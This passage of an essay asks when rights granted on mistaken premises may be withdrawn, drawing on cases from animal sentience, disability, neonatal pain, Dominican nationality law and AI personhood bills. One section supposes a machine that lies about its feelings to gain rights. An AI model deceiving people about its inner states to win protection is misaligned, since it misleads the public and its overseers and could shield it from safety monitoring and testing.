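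The requirement is also blunt. Once Judge Paul found that Crocker had acted unfairly, she did not consider how serious the unfairness was or how long ago it happened. A proportionality test like the one in *Rottmann* would have let her weigh both. Crocker might still have lost, because the ban on belonging to two tribes protects other members from people who want a share of both tribes' resources. But the tribe would have had to explain why a few months of belonging to both tribes justified ending Crocker's membership after 27 years of belonging to only one.

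### A holder that cannot lie

Crocker, Rottmann and the others could understand a question and choose how to answer it, which fish cannot do. If the fish-stick company faked the experiments, the fish had no part in the fraud. A robot built to beg for protection would have no part in its manufacturer's fraud either. To be guilty of deceit, a being has to understand what it is doing and be answerable for it, and on most views anything that can do this has moral status. So if a holder turns out to have no moral status, it was not guilty of deceit, and desert gives no reason to take its rights away. If it also has no interests, losing them could not punish it.

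A machine that lied about its feelings to gain rights would complicate this. Accusing it of lying implies that it had aims and something like beliefs, and on Feinberg's account those might be enough to give it interests. The lie would then be evidence that the machine had some moral status, though perhaps less than it claimed. DeGrazia and Millum would say that it had no moral status if it felt nothing. They could perhaps say that it did wrong even though nobody could wrong it, but taking away its rights would still be pointless as a punishment.

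Whoever arranged the deception is to blame. The state could prosecute the fish-stick company, take the profits it made from the ban and use them to compensate the fishing crews. The company should not be able to defend the ban by citing the factories it built while the ban was in force. Workers who took jobs there in good faith are more like the student who bought the car, and they could fairly ask for time to find other work.

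The company's guilt does not count against the fish either. If honest experiments later showed that fish do feel pain, the fish would be in a better position than an applicant who lied but was qualified all along, because the fish never lied. The legislature would then have the same reason to protect them as it would if the company had never existed.

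## How certain the discovery must be

In these examples, fish gain or lose protection when researchers show what fish feel, and the researchers are nearly always right. Real researchers are sometimes wrong, so a legislature that takes away a right because of a new finding may be replacing one mistake with a worse one.

### Whose words they were

In the early 1990s, thousands of American parents came to believe that children who had never spoken could write. In a method called facilitated communication, a facilitator supported the hand or arm of a person with autism or another severe disability over a keyboard, and the person seemed to type fluent sentences. Rosemary Crossley had developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States.

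*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) tested the method on twelve people at a center for autism in New York. Each person was shown a picture of an everyday object and asked to name it. Sometimes the facilitator saw the same picture, sometimes a different one and sometimes none. Nobody typed the right name unless the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the two pictures differed, the typed word often named the facilitator's picture. The facilitators had been writing the messages without realizing it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board. Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the controlled tests in 2014 and reached the same conclusion.

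The tests were a rebutting discovery about who wrote the messages, because they showed that the disabled people had not written them. They were only an undercutting discovery about what those people could think. They removed a reason to believe that a particular child understood poetry, but a child who cannot type may still understand a good deal.

The tests had no bearing on anyone's moral status. These people felt pain, enjoyed company and belonged to families before anyone held their hands over a keyboard, and most accounts of moral status rest on capacities or relationships like these. Even a Kantian, who bases moral status on rational agency, learned from the tests only that one source of evidence about it was worthless.

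Some legal questions did depend on the messages. A New Jersey professor who had been a nonspeaking man's facilitator had sex with him and said he had consented by typing. If the words were hers, he had not consented. So the discovery strengthened his claim to protection, even though people had been wrong about his abilities. An appeals court overturned her first conviction, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

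### Operations without anesthetic

For much of the twentieth century, many doctors believed that newborn babies felt little or no pain. They thought a baby's cries and movements were reflexes, and pointed out that many of its nerves still lacked myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. They also feared, with some reason, that anesthetics would kill very small patients. Surgeons therefore operated on some premature babies after giving them a drug that paralyzed them but did not relieve pain.

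Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery of this kind in Washington in 1985, and she learned about it only after he died. When she complained, the anesthesiologist replied that nobody had ever demonstrated that premature babies feel pain.

In *Randomised Trial of Fentanyl Anaesthesia in Preterm Babies Undergoing Surgery*, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987) studied sixteen babies who needed a similar operation. All of them received a paralyzing drug and nitrous oxide, and half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. Stress hormones rose much more in the babies without fentanyl, who also had more complications afterward. The same year, Anand and Paul Hickey answered the argument about nerves. Missing myelin slows a signal, but the signal travels a shorter distance in a baby, and adults also feel pain through nerves that have little or no myelin. The American Academy of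 Pediatrics soon advised doctors to give newborns anesthesia under the usual guidelines.

Stress hormones do not prove that a baby feels anything, since a body can react to injury without experience. Stronger evidence came in 2015, when Goksan and colleagues scanned newborns while lightly poking their feet and found activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions that were active in adults who felt pain. But it would have been unreasonable to wait for those scans. The doctors were wrong to treat the lack of proof that babies feel pain as a good reason to think that they don't.

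### Patients who could not answer

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes but never respond to anyone. Doctors long assumed these patients were unaware of their surroundings. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one of them, a 23-year-old woman, to imagine playing tennis while they scanned her brain. The scan looked like those of healthy volunteers imagining the same thing.

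Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults at six research centers, 241 of whom made no visible response to commands. The researchers gave patients instructions, such as to imagine a movement, and checked brain scans or electrical recordings for signs that the patients were following them. They found such signs in 60 of the 241, or 25 percent. The share may differ elsewhere, because patients at specialized centers may not be typical.

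The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands, at least sometimes, but only 43 of them, or 38 percent, did so on the brain tests. The tests therefore missed most of the patients known to be able to follow commands, perhaps because the task was tiring or they fell asleep.

A patient who fails such a test may well be aware. Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient has a 50 percent chance of being aware, the test never indicates awareness in a patient who lacks it, and it misses aware patients as often as it did in the second group. A failed test should then lower the doctor's estimate only to about 38 percent, which would be weak support for taking anything away from the patient.

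These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are right. But they show that a whole profession can confidently deny an experience that matters enormously, and that the beings who have it may be unable to object.

### Comparing the two mistakes

How sure someone needs to be depends partly on what each possible mistake would cost. A simple rule, which comes from no court or statute, makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the being really has the moral status in question. Let *W* be the harm of wrongly removing its rights, *C* the cost to others of wrongly keeping them, and *T* the cost of the change itself, such as the disruption to people who relied on the old arrangement. Then remove the rights only if

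(1 − *p*)*C* > *pW* + *T*.

The left side is the expected loss that removing the rights would prevent, since keeping them is a mistake only if the being lacks the status. The right side is the expected harm to the being, plus a loss that people will bear whether or not the being has the status.

Suppose wrongly keeping the rights causes a loss of 1 unit, wrongly removing them causes a loss of 20, and the change itself causes a loss of 0.3. The rule then favors removal only if 1 − *p* is greater than 20*p* + 0.3, so *p* must be below about 3.3 percent. A legislature would have to be almost 97 percent sure that the being lacks the status.

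A larger *C* can reverse the answer. Take a being with a 15 percent chance of having the status. When *C* is 1, removal can be expected to save 0.85 and cost 3.3, so the rights should stay. When *C* is 10, removal can be expected to save 8.5 and still costs only 3.3, so the rights should go. With *W* at 20 and *T* at 0.3, the limit on *p* changes as follows:

| Cost of wrongly keeping the rights (*C*) | Remove them only if *p* is below |
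|---|---|
| 0.2 | No value of *p* is low enough |
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 83% |

In the first row, the rights should stay even if everyone is certain that the being lacks the supposed moral status, because taking them back would do more harm than the mistake does.

The rule partly supports defenders of finality, because it sets a higher threshold for granting rights than for keeping them. Suppose that *C* is again 1 and that the burden of granting rights is also 0.3. A legislature should then give rights to a being that has none only if *p* is above about 6.2 percent. A being with a 5 percent chance of having the status should keep its rights if it has them, but should not receive them if it doesn't. This will look unfair to a similar being that never received rights, and the unfairness grows with *T*.

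If the legislature learns that the fish-stick company faked its experiments, *p* should fall to whatever the remaining evidence supports. That evidence includes the honest experiments with morphine, so *p* would probably stay well above 3.3 percent. For *p* to fall that low, the legislature would need good evidence that fish feel nothing.

Philosophers who think rights are meant to rule out this kind of calculation will object to the rule. If it is wrong to kill one person to save several, it may also be wrong to risk killing a person because the expected benefits are greater. One could accommodate this objection by making *W* very large. But if *W* is infinite, the rule forbids removing rights from anything with the slightest chance of moral status, even a toaster, so these philosophers also need to say which chances are small enough to ignore. The rule doesn't provide that threshold, and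 its other numbers are no easier to justify. It is most useful for finding out whether two people disagree about what the being is like or about how bad a mistake would be.

### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

Schwitzgebel describes a future AI system as having "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it is a person, deserving the same consideration as a human being, but also reasonable to think it falls far short of one. He expects people to build such systems before they agree on a theory of consciousness, and he calls the resulting choice the Full Rights Dilemma. Giving such a system full rights might mean sacrificing human beings for a machine that feels nothing, but refusing them might amount to slavery or murder.

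He supposes that a system has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Its owner wants to delete it and spend the money on a streaming subscription. He compares deleting the system to rolling a die to get the subscription, when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. Almost nobody would think it acceptable to roll. The rule gives the same answer, because *C* is only a few dollars and *W* is a death.

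His other example makes *C* much larger. A fire threatens six robots in one room and five people in another, and rescuers can save only one group. If the robots have equal rights, rescuers should save the six robots and let the five people die, even though the robots are probably no more conscious than toasters. If each robot has a 15 percent chance of mattering as much as a person, the six together count for an expected 0.9 of a person, so a rescuer who cares about expected losses should save the humans.

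In a later blog post, *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers giving such a system 15 percent of the moral weight of a human. A rescuer would save seven of them over one human, but not six, and each might have 15 percent of a vote. He finds this unsatisfactory because the systems would be badly oppressed if they are persons, and large numbers of them could still swing elections if they are not. The discount would also be hard to put into practice. If stealing from one drew only 15 percent of the usual penalty, a thief might still profit.

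The rule above instead uses the 15 percent to decide whether a being should have a right at all. But his first objection still applies, because anyone who removes the rights of a being with a 15 percent chance of personhood takes a 15 percent chance of wronging a person, however good their reasons are.

The danger is smaller if people apply the rule to one right at a time. Protection from assault matters greatly to a being that can suffer and places little burden on others, whereas the right to vote could burden others heavily if the being can copy itself a million times. Schwitzgebel suggests a similar approach called "patchy rights", with full rights in some areas and none in others. He would prefer that nobody create such systems unless it is truly necessary, which doesn't help when a being already has rights, but he thinks patchy rights might be the best option once the systems exist.

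### The costs of seeing minds that are not there

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) lists several harms that *C* might include if people attribute consciousness to a machine that has none. They might spend money and care on it that humans or animals need. They might feel obliged to let it stop working whenever it seemed to suffer. Political rights for the machine could forbid the close monitoring and deceptive tests that engineers use to check whether it is safe. People might also form deep friendships with something that only appears to care about them.

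Some of these harms fall on the person who makes the mistake, who may consider the friendship worth having. The effect on safety is more serious because strangers would bear it. If a machine might cause a disaster and its rights prevent anyone from testing it, *C* could be large enough to outweigh even a substantial chance that the machine is conscious. This is a reason to limit the rights that block testing, but it doesn't justify cruelty to the machine, which would make nobody safer.

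Chandaria and colleagues think the opposite mistake could be even worse, since people might copy a suffering machine many times. They also show how little agreement there is about *p*. They built a model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. Its answers for current chatbots ranged from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not an estimate of the real range.

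With *C* at 1 and *W* at 20, a chatbot that had rights would lose them at one end of this range and easily keep them at the other, even though people at the two ends could agree about everything the chatbot does. So a government that says it has discovered that a machine is not conscious may only have adopted a different theory. That might be reasonable, but it is a weaker basis for removing rights than a new fact about the machine, because the next government may prefer another theory.

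### Juliana Deguis Pierre's birth certificate

The rule also assumes that people estimate *p* honestly. Officials who dislike a group have a motive to find mistakes in its members' papers.

Juliana Deguis Pierre was born in Yamasá, Dominican Republic, in April 1984 to two Haitian laborers, and officials registered her as Dominican. By her account, when she applied for an identity card in 2008, officials confiscated her birth certificate and told her she could not have a card because her surnames were Haitian.

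She took the Central Electoral Board, which runs the civil registry, to a local court. The board sent nobody to the hearing and provided no documents. Although the board had her original birth certificate, the judge rejected her claim in July 2012 because it was up to her to prove it and she had brought only a photocopy.

When she appealed, the board now argued that her parents had registered her illegally, and that an illegal registration gives no right to nationality. The constitution in force when she was born gave citizenship to everyone born in the country, except the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". On September 23, 2013, the Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic held in *Ruling TC/0168/13* that her parents had been in transit, so she had no right to be Dominican. The majority quoted a Colombian decision that an official's error is not a reason to grant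 someone nationality. The American judges in Moncada's case reasoned similarly.

But officials in Moncada's case had learned something about his father's rank, whereas no new facts had emerged in hers. Her birth certificate had always identified her parents as Haitian. The alleged mistake was entirely one of classification and depended on the meaning of "in transit".

Justice Ana Isabel Bonilla dissented, arguing that people in transit are people passing through. She noted that a 1939 regulation defined them as those whose main purpose was to travel on to another destination. Deguis Pierre's parents had stayed for a long time and had shown the registrar papers identifying them as farm workers. Bonilla argued that being in the country illegally did not put them in transit. Perdomo Cordero (2016), in *Análisis crítico de la sentencia TC/0168/13*, adds that the country relied on Haitian labor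 for most of the twentieth century, especially in sugar, and let tens of thousands of workers settle without residence permits.

The majority did have some support. A 2004 law classed non-residents as people in transit, and the Dominican Supreme Court upheld it in 2005. But Deguis Pierre was born twenty years before that law, and the constitution did not expressly exclude the children of people in the country illegally until 2010. Perdomo Cordero mainly objects that the majority applied this later standard to everyone born since 1929.

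### Back to 1929

The exception for people in transit had entered the constitution in June 1929, and the majority ordered the board to search every birth register since then. Officials were to list the foreigners whom their predecessors had registered illegally, move these births into separate books, and have the foreign ministry notify the people concerned. The ministry could therefore tell a woman born in 1930, at the age of 83, that she had never been Dominican.

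Nobody knows exactly how many people this affected. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (2013) cited a 2012 survey that counted 244,151 people born in the country to at least one foreign parent. Of these, 209,912 had a parent of Haitian origin. Some of them had one Dominican parent and so a separate claim to nationality, but the count left out grandchildren whose status depended on theirs. The United Nations refugee agency later estimated that 133,770 people in the country might be stateless.

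The majority said Deguis Pierre did not risk statelessness, because Haiti's constitution gives nationality to the children of Haitians. But a right to Haitian nationality is of little use to someone who has no Haitian documents and has never lived in Haiti. The Commission warned that many people could be left stateless, and said that a measure which falls disproportionately on one group is a form of discrimination.

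In *Case of Expelled Dominicans and Haitians v. Dominican Republic* (2014), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the country had violated people's rights to a nationality, a name and recognition as persons before the law. CEJIL (2014), an organization involved in the case, reported that the judges also criticized the 2013 ruling for its discriminatory effects. Less than two weeks after the judgment became public, the Dominican Constitutional Court annulled the country's 1999 acceptance of the Inter-American Court's authority. Perdomo Cordero notes that the annulment was retroactive, in an attempt to free the country from judgments it had already lost.

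The Dominican legislature had tried to limit the damage in May 2014 with Law 169-14, in which it promised to restore nationality to people who had been in the civil registry (Group A). People who had never been registered (Group B) had to enroll as foreigners in the country of their birth and could later apply for naturalization. AJWS's *Dreams Deferred* (2017) describes interviews with 24 people in Group A, of whom 23 had no valid identity card. One of them, a former army corporal, could not enroll at a university because his card no longer worked. The sample was not random, so the share without a valid card may be lower in Group A as a whole.

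Thirteen years after the ruling, the problem remains unsolved. Presidential decrees in 2020 and 2021 granted naturalization to 800 people, according to Acento's *TC obliga a juramentar a naturalizados que esperan desde 2020*, but the interior ministry did not swear them in, as the law requires before naturalization takes effect. Rosario (2026) reports in *El TC ordena concluir en 10 días la naturalización de haitianos* that in July 2026 the Constitutional Court gave the ministry ten days to finish the process for 16 people and set a fine of 5,000 pesos for each day of delay. That September, protesters outside the National Palace said that even people who once had Dominican documents still struggle to renew or use them, according to Dominican Today's *Organizations rally outside National Palace for recognition of nationality* (2026).

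It is hard to prove whether the correction was a pretext. The majority insisted that nobody was discriminating and that the registry's failings also affected many Dominicans. About 86 percent of the people in the survey had a Haitian parent, so any strict rule about foreign parents would mostly have affected people of Haitian descent. The refusal in 2008 is better evidence of a pretext, if it happened as Deguis Pierre described, because a surname does not show whether someone's parents were in transit. The majority also blamed the state for decades of poor record keeping but made the people in the records bear the consequences, which also suggests a pretext. The British Parliament, by contrast, changed the law in 2023 to protect people in a similar position.

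### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof protects status-holders from sincere judges as well as hostile ones. Both can write the same opinion and cause the holder the same loss, so protection should not depend on catching officials in bad faith.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove the status. Roman law put it there when someone claimed that a person living as free was really a slave. The local judge in Deguis Pierre's case put the burden on her, with the absurd result that the board won by keeping the document she needed. Officials who hold the evidence should at least have to produce it.

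They should also have to show that the premise is false, not merely that the original evidence was poor. Many honest people have poor evidence because witnesses die and village registrars make spelling mistakes. The board itself complained of forgeries and badly kept books. If poor evidence were enough, a government could put anyone's status at risk by keeping bad records.

The strength of proof required depends on *C* and *W*. A person who loses a nationality can also lose work, schooling and the right to remain in their home country, while one more citizen usually burdens everyone else very little. This supports a standard at least as strict as the "clear and convincing" proof that the trial judge found in Moncada's case. The standard could be lower if the holder's rights endangered other people.

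Better proof of the facts would not have helped Deguis Pierre, however, because the two sides mainly disagreed about the meaning of two words in the constitution. When only the officials' reading of a rule has changed, they should have to explain why the people who lived under the old reading must bear the burden of the new one. The Dominican court's majority could have applied its reading to future births and left the existing registers alone.

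A demanding standard could let a company win rights for its robots and keep them forever, because nobody may ever be able to prove that the robots feel nothing. The rule reduces this risk by requiring only that *p* be low, not zero. There was never much reason to think that a vacuum cleaner suffers, so no brain scan is needed to show that *p* is tiny. For a more sophisticated robot, the company usually knows far more than the state about how it works and what its designers trained it to say. If the company refuses to disclose this, a judge could reasonably assume that the evidence is unfavorable. A judge should be slower to assume this when a person fails to produce a birth certificate, especially if the government took it away.

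## Ways of changing the rights

When officials can prove that a status rested on a false premise, they can cancel it or leave it as it is. They can also change it for only some holders, compensate the people who relied on it, or keep it and give a better reason for it.

Suppose a coastal state bans catching or killing marsh whelks, a kind of edible sea snail, after a laboratory reports that they guard their injuries and stop doing so when given anesthetic. Over the next eight years, courts convict thirty people of taking whelks, and one, a diver, spends two months in jail. The state signs a ten-year contract with a firm that patrols the whelk beds. Then the laboratory discovers that somebody mislabeled the tanks. The animals in the experiment were reef snails, a distant relative with a nearly identical shell, and nobody has ever tested a marsh whelk.

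This discovery undercuts the evidence that whelks feel pain but doesn't show that they feel none, so they may still feel it. The data are still just as good as evidence about reef snails, and one legislator has now proposed protecting the snails. The table lists the legislature's options from most to least severe.

| What the legislature does | Past convictions | Patrol contract | Marsh whelks | Reef snails |
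|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the ban as void from the start | Courts overturn all thirty | Loses its basis, though the firm should keep its pay for past work | Fishing resumes at once | Fishers may ignore a new ban, hoping that it will vanish too |
| Repeals the ban from now on | Stand, unless the governor grants pardons | Ends early | Fishing resumes on a set date | Can get protection based on the experiment |
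| Closes the ban to newcomers | Stand | Continues, for fewer whelks each year | Living whelks keep protection, but their offspring have none | Get nothing, if "newcomers" includes new species |
| Gives whelks a lesser status | Stand | Shrinks to checking how fishers kill whelks | Fishers may kill them, but only quickly | Could start with the lesser status |
| Repeals the ban and compensates people | Stand, perhaps with refunds of fines | Ends early, and the state pays the firm's losses | Fishing resumes on a set date | Legislators know what another mistake would cost |
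| Keeps the ban for a new, stated reason | Stand | Continues | Keep full protection | Depends on the new reason |

### Erasing the ban or ending it

Repealing a law usually leaves past punishments in place. Since 1871, a US federal statute has preserved penalties under repealed laws unless Congress expressly says otherwise. To clear the thirty people, the legislature would have to declare that the ban never had any effect.

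The diver has a fair complaint, since the state jailed her for harming whelks when nobody had shown that they could be harmed. But she broke a valid law, and as far as she knew, the whelks felt pain. Other divers obeyed the same law and lost eight years of income. A pardon from the governor would give her some relief without implying that the others had been free to fish all along.

Declaring the ban void from the start does whelks no more harm than ending it now, because a whelk that nobody caught last year is no worse off if a judge later decides that catching it would have been legal. Citizens can lose much more from a retroactive change, since they may have to repay benefits and their children can lose citizenship too. De Groot and Wautelet therefore advise states never to treat a nationality granted by mistake as void. In the whelk case, only people such as the patrol firm's employees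 have reason to fear a retroactive change.

### Closing the ban to newcomers

Letting present holders keep a status while refusing it to others makes sense for people. A state that has mistakenly registered some children as citizens can let them stay citizens and turn away later applicants, because only the registered children have planned their lives around being citizens. Whelks don't make plans, so a whelk alive today has no better claim than one that hatches next year. The rule would also be awkward to enforce, because inspectors would have to work out each whelk's age.

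The US government has done something similar with whole species. The Endangered Species Act distinguishes endangered species, which are in danger of extinction, from threatened species, which are likely to become endangered. Under a "blanket rule", the Fish and Wildlife Service gave threatened species the same protections as endangered ones unless it wrote a special rule for them. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions*, the Service dropped the blanket rule for newly listed species in 2019, restored it in 2024, and dropped it again for species listed on or after August 20, 2026.

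If the legislature copied this approach, it would keep the ban that protects marsh whelks, which nobody has tested, and leave reef snails unprotected, even though they have shown signs of pain.

### A lesser status, money or a new reason

A lesser status fits the evidence better. The legislature could allow fishing but require fishers to kill whelks quickly instead of boiling them alive. This would burden the fishers little and spare the whelks much suffering if they feel pain. Protections like this satisfy the rule for comparing mistakes even when the chance of moral status is low.

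Officials already downgrade species this way. In a rule published in May, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) moved a plant called the rough popcornflower from endangered to threatened because it was recovering, and wrote new protections for it. A legislature that downgrades whelks to correct a mistake cannot cite a similar improvement, and it should admit that the lesser status is a precaution.

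Compensation can accompany any of the harsher options. The patrol firm has the simplest claim, since it hired people because the state promised ten years of work. The divers who obeyed the ban bore the cost of the whelks' rights rather than relying on them, and governments do not usually pay people for losses caused by ordinary regulation. If the state pays only the firm, those who profited from the mistake will do better than those who suffered from it. The divers might instead have a claim against the laboratory, if it was careless.

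Whelks cannot use money. If they do feel pain, compensating everyone else will not make repeal any less of a wrong to the whelks.

The mildest option is to keep the ban but openly give a different reason for it, such as the difficulty of telling species apart. The U.S. list of endangered wildlife, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center reproduces it, also covers species that officials treat as endangered because people may confuse them with endangered ones. Similarly, if the legislature protects reef snails, it could protect marsh whelks too, because an inspector could not tell their shells apart.

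The whelks' protection would then depend on the reef snails', and it would make sense only where both species live. It could also end if somebody invented a quick way to tell the two apart. Stating the new reason openly lets the divers raise these objections. If the legislators left the old ban in place and stopped talking about pain, nobody would know what evidence could change it.

The legislature could combine several options. It could reopen a single bay for two years, require quick killing there, and pay to finally test whether marsh whelks feel pain. If they do, it could restore the full ban, and far fewer whelks would have died than after a general repeal. This seems to me the best response, because a finding about mislabeled tanks gives very little reason to do anything that cannot be undone.

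### Section 48

Some laws set out in advance how officials should handle mistakes. Section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 covers unlawful official decisions. The law firm MTR Legal, in *Incorrectness of an administrative act*, includes decisions in which officials got the facts wrong. According to the firm's *Legal Lexicon*, officials may withdraw such a decision but do not have to, and they must first weigh public and private interests. They can withdraw it retroactively or only from then on.

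Money and similar benefits get the most protection. Officials may not take them back if the recipient's reliance on them deserves protection, and Bavaria's version of the rule, which came up in Rottmann's case, has the same limit. Reliance usually deserves protection if the person has spent the money or made arrangements that are hard to reverse. Officials can withdraw other benefits more easily, but on request they must compensate the person for losses from relying on them in good faith.

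The exceptions, such as fraud, are also the same as Bavaria's. When one of them applies, officials normally withdraw the benefit retroactively.

Officials have one year to act after they learn of facts that justify withdrawal, except in cases of fraud, threats or bribery, where this limit does not apply. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 1984 that the year begins only when officials have realized that the decision was unlawful and know everything else they need to decide. On that reading, the Grand Ronde tribe might have had a year from its audit in 2013, although it had known the underlying facts since 1986. Miller's approach was better for the members because he counted the 27 years between those dates.

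Section 48 covers measures that regulate an individual case, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)* describes them, so it would not apply to the whelk ban, which is a general law. It would apply, however, if officials paid a diver to retrain because they wrongly thought she had held a whelk license. She could keep the money if she had spent it on a course in good faith, but she would have to repay it, even twenty years later, if she had forged the license.

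Germany now has a separate rule for naturalization, which officials can withdraw only within ten years and only if the applicant used deceit, threats, bribery or deliberately false information. An official's honest mistake is not enough. This difference is sensible because compensation can cover the price of a course, but it can't replace a lost nationality.

### Species listed by mistake

The Endangered Species Act comes closer to the whelk case, because it protects animals on the basis of scientific evidence that may be wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) gave three reasons for taking a species off the list: extinction, recovery and "original data for classification in error". The Florida population of the Pine Barrens treefrog is an example of the third. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1977, when biologists knew of only a few places where it lived. They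 later found it in many more, and the Service took it off the list in 1983.

The current regulation no longer mentions errors in the original data. According to the eCFR's *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat*, current as of June 2026, a species comes off the list if "new information" since the original decision shows that it is not endangered or threatened, or that the listed group does not meet the law's definition of a species.

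Under this wording, an undercutting discovery is not enough. If biologists learned that somebody had invented the original count of a rare frog, they would still have to show that the frog was not in danger. The older regulation also required this evidence, despite its emphasis on error. A similar rule for sentience would keep the whelk ban in place until somebody tested whelks.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2025) proposes changing the wording again. It would delete the requirement for new information, so a species would come off the list if it does not meet the definition, whatever the reason. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty* describes this as a return to the 2019 text. The department's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation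 Reform* (July 2026) covers final rules on other parts of the Act.

The change has some merit, since it seems odd that officials who misread good data when they listed a species must wait for new data to correct the mistake. But the change would also let them remove a species from the list by rereading the same file, which is how Juliana Deguis Pierre lost her nationality. Requiring new information makes it harder for officials to present a change of policy as a discovery.

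A court can also undo a listing without any finding that the animals are safe. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed the lesser prairie-chicken, a kind of grouse, in November 2022, and Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas sued the following March. The Service later conceded that it had not properly justified treating the birds as two separate populations. In February 2026, in response to a court order, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) took both populations off the list. Correcting this classification error ended the birds' federal protection whether or not they still needed it.

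### Britain's Animal Sentience Committee

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers cephalopods such as octopuses, decapods such as crabs and lobsters, and all vertebrates except humans. It set up the Animal Sentience Committee, a group of experts who report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm these animals. Ministers have three months to answer each report in a statement to Parliament. The committee has examined laws on dangerous dogs, rented homes and online safety. The Act gives animals no rights that anyone can enforce against a fisher or a cook.

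Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, points out that the committee may examine policies but does not have to, and that the Act never defines the "due regard" ministers should have for animals. The committee offers mild protection, because it chooses its own cases and can only ask for an answer.

It is easier to add an animal to the list than to remove one. Under the Act's *Supplementary and general* provisions, a minister can add any invertebrate if both Houses of Parliament approve. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that the minister may do this if they conclude that the animal is sentient. The Act gives ministers no power to remove one. A minister who trusted the mislabeled experiment could therefore have added marsh whelks by regulation, but removing them would take a new Act of Parliament. This imbalance is easy to defend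 while the list only obliges ministers to think about animals, since a mistaken entry does very little harm.

The way of changing the 2022 Act's list of animals would be harder to defend if more depended on the list. In the committee's February letter to members of Parliament, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) complain that British laws define "animal" inconsistently. The law on animal experiments leaves out decapods, so researchers can do painful experiments on crabs without a license. Meredith and Hawkins want the other laws to refer to the definition in the 2022 Act, so that one update would change them all. They also ask for clear processes for reviewing evidence of sentience.

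Each of these two proposals depends on the other. Under a shared definition, one mislabeled tank could change the rules on farming, slaughter and research at once. A regular review would be more likely to catch the error, but officials would still need a quicker way to remove an animal from the definition than passing an Act.

### State laws that deny AI a status

Some American legislators have tried to settle the status of AI systems before anyone grants them rights. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have since 2022 introduced bills that ban legal personhood for AI, declare that it is not conscious, or include related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted such laws by mid-2026.

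Other states are still trying to pass bans. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the state's AI bills stalled that session. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). It was still in committee in April, and *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) suggests that it has little chance this year. A Democrat in Kentucky proposed a ban in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

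Tony Rost, director of The Harder Problem, criticizes these measures in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). None has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it, or a process for reviewing the science. Rost objects that a declaration would have the same wording whether it was right or wrong, and would contain no way to correct an error. He does not think current systems are strong candidates for consciousness. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years.

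Rost suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have expired after ten years unless renewed. At the least, he says, legislators should have to review a ban if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. He also names Britain's committee as a model, but it is a poor fit because Parliament listed the animals that qualify, and the committee says defining sentience is not its job.

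Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood, appeals to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. He also told Route Fifty, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), that courts must blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a proposal with a similar aim. *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* (Straight Arrow News) quotes Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI is a tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. The earliest laws were mostly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature, and Idaho's ban also covers animals and "environmental elements" (*Idaho Legislation*).

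The worry about responsibility is reasonable, but it is not a reason to declare that AI cannot be conscious. A state can make companies pay for the harm their systems do whether or not the systems feel anything. Claggett's religious reason supports a permanent ban, since no experiment could refute it. But legislators ten years from now may not share his theology, and a sunset clause would let them decide for themselves.

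Rost overstates the problem when he says that laws banning AI personhood close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) more accurately describes these laws as mainly stopping judges from recognizing AI personhood. If such a law expired, judges could consider the question again, but the expiry itself would not give any machine a right.

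A sunset clause is much safer in a law that denies rights than in one that grants them. If the whelk ban had expired automatically after eight years, a legislature too divided to vote would have ended the whelks' protection without anyone having to show that whelks feel nothing. A compulsory review is better for a law that grants rights, because the rights continue until somebody makes a case against them.

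### Whether revisable rights are worth less

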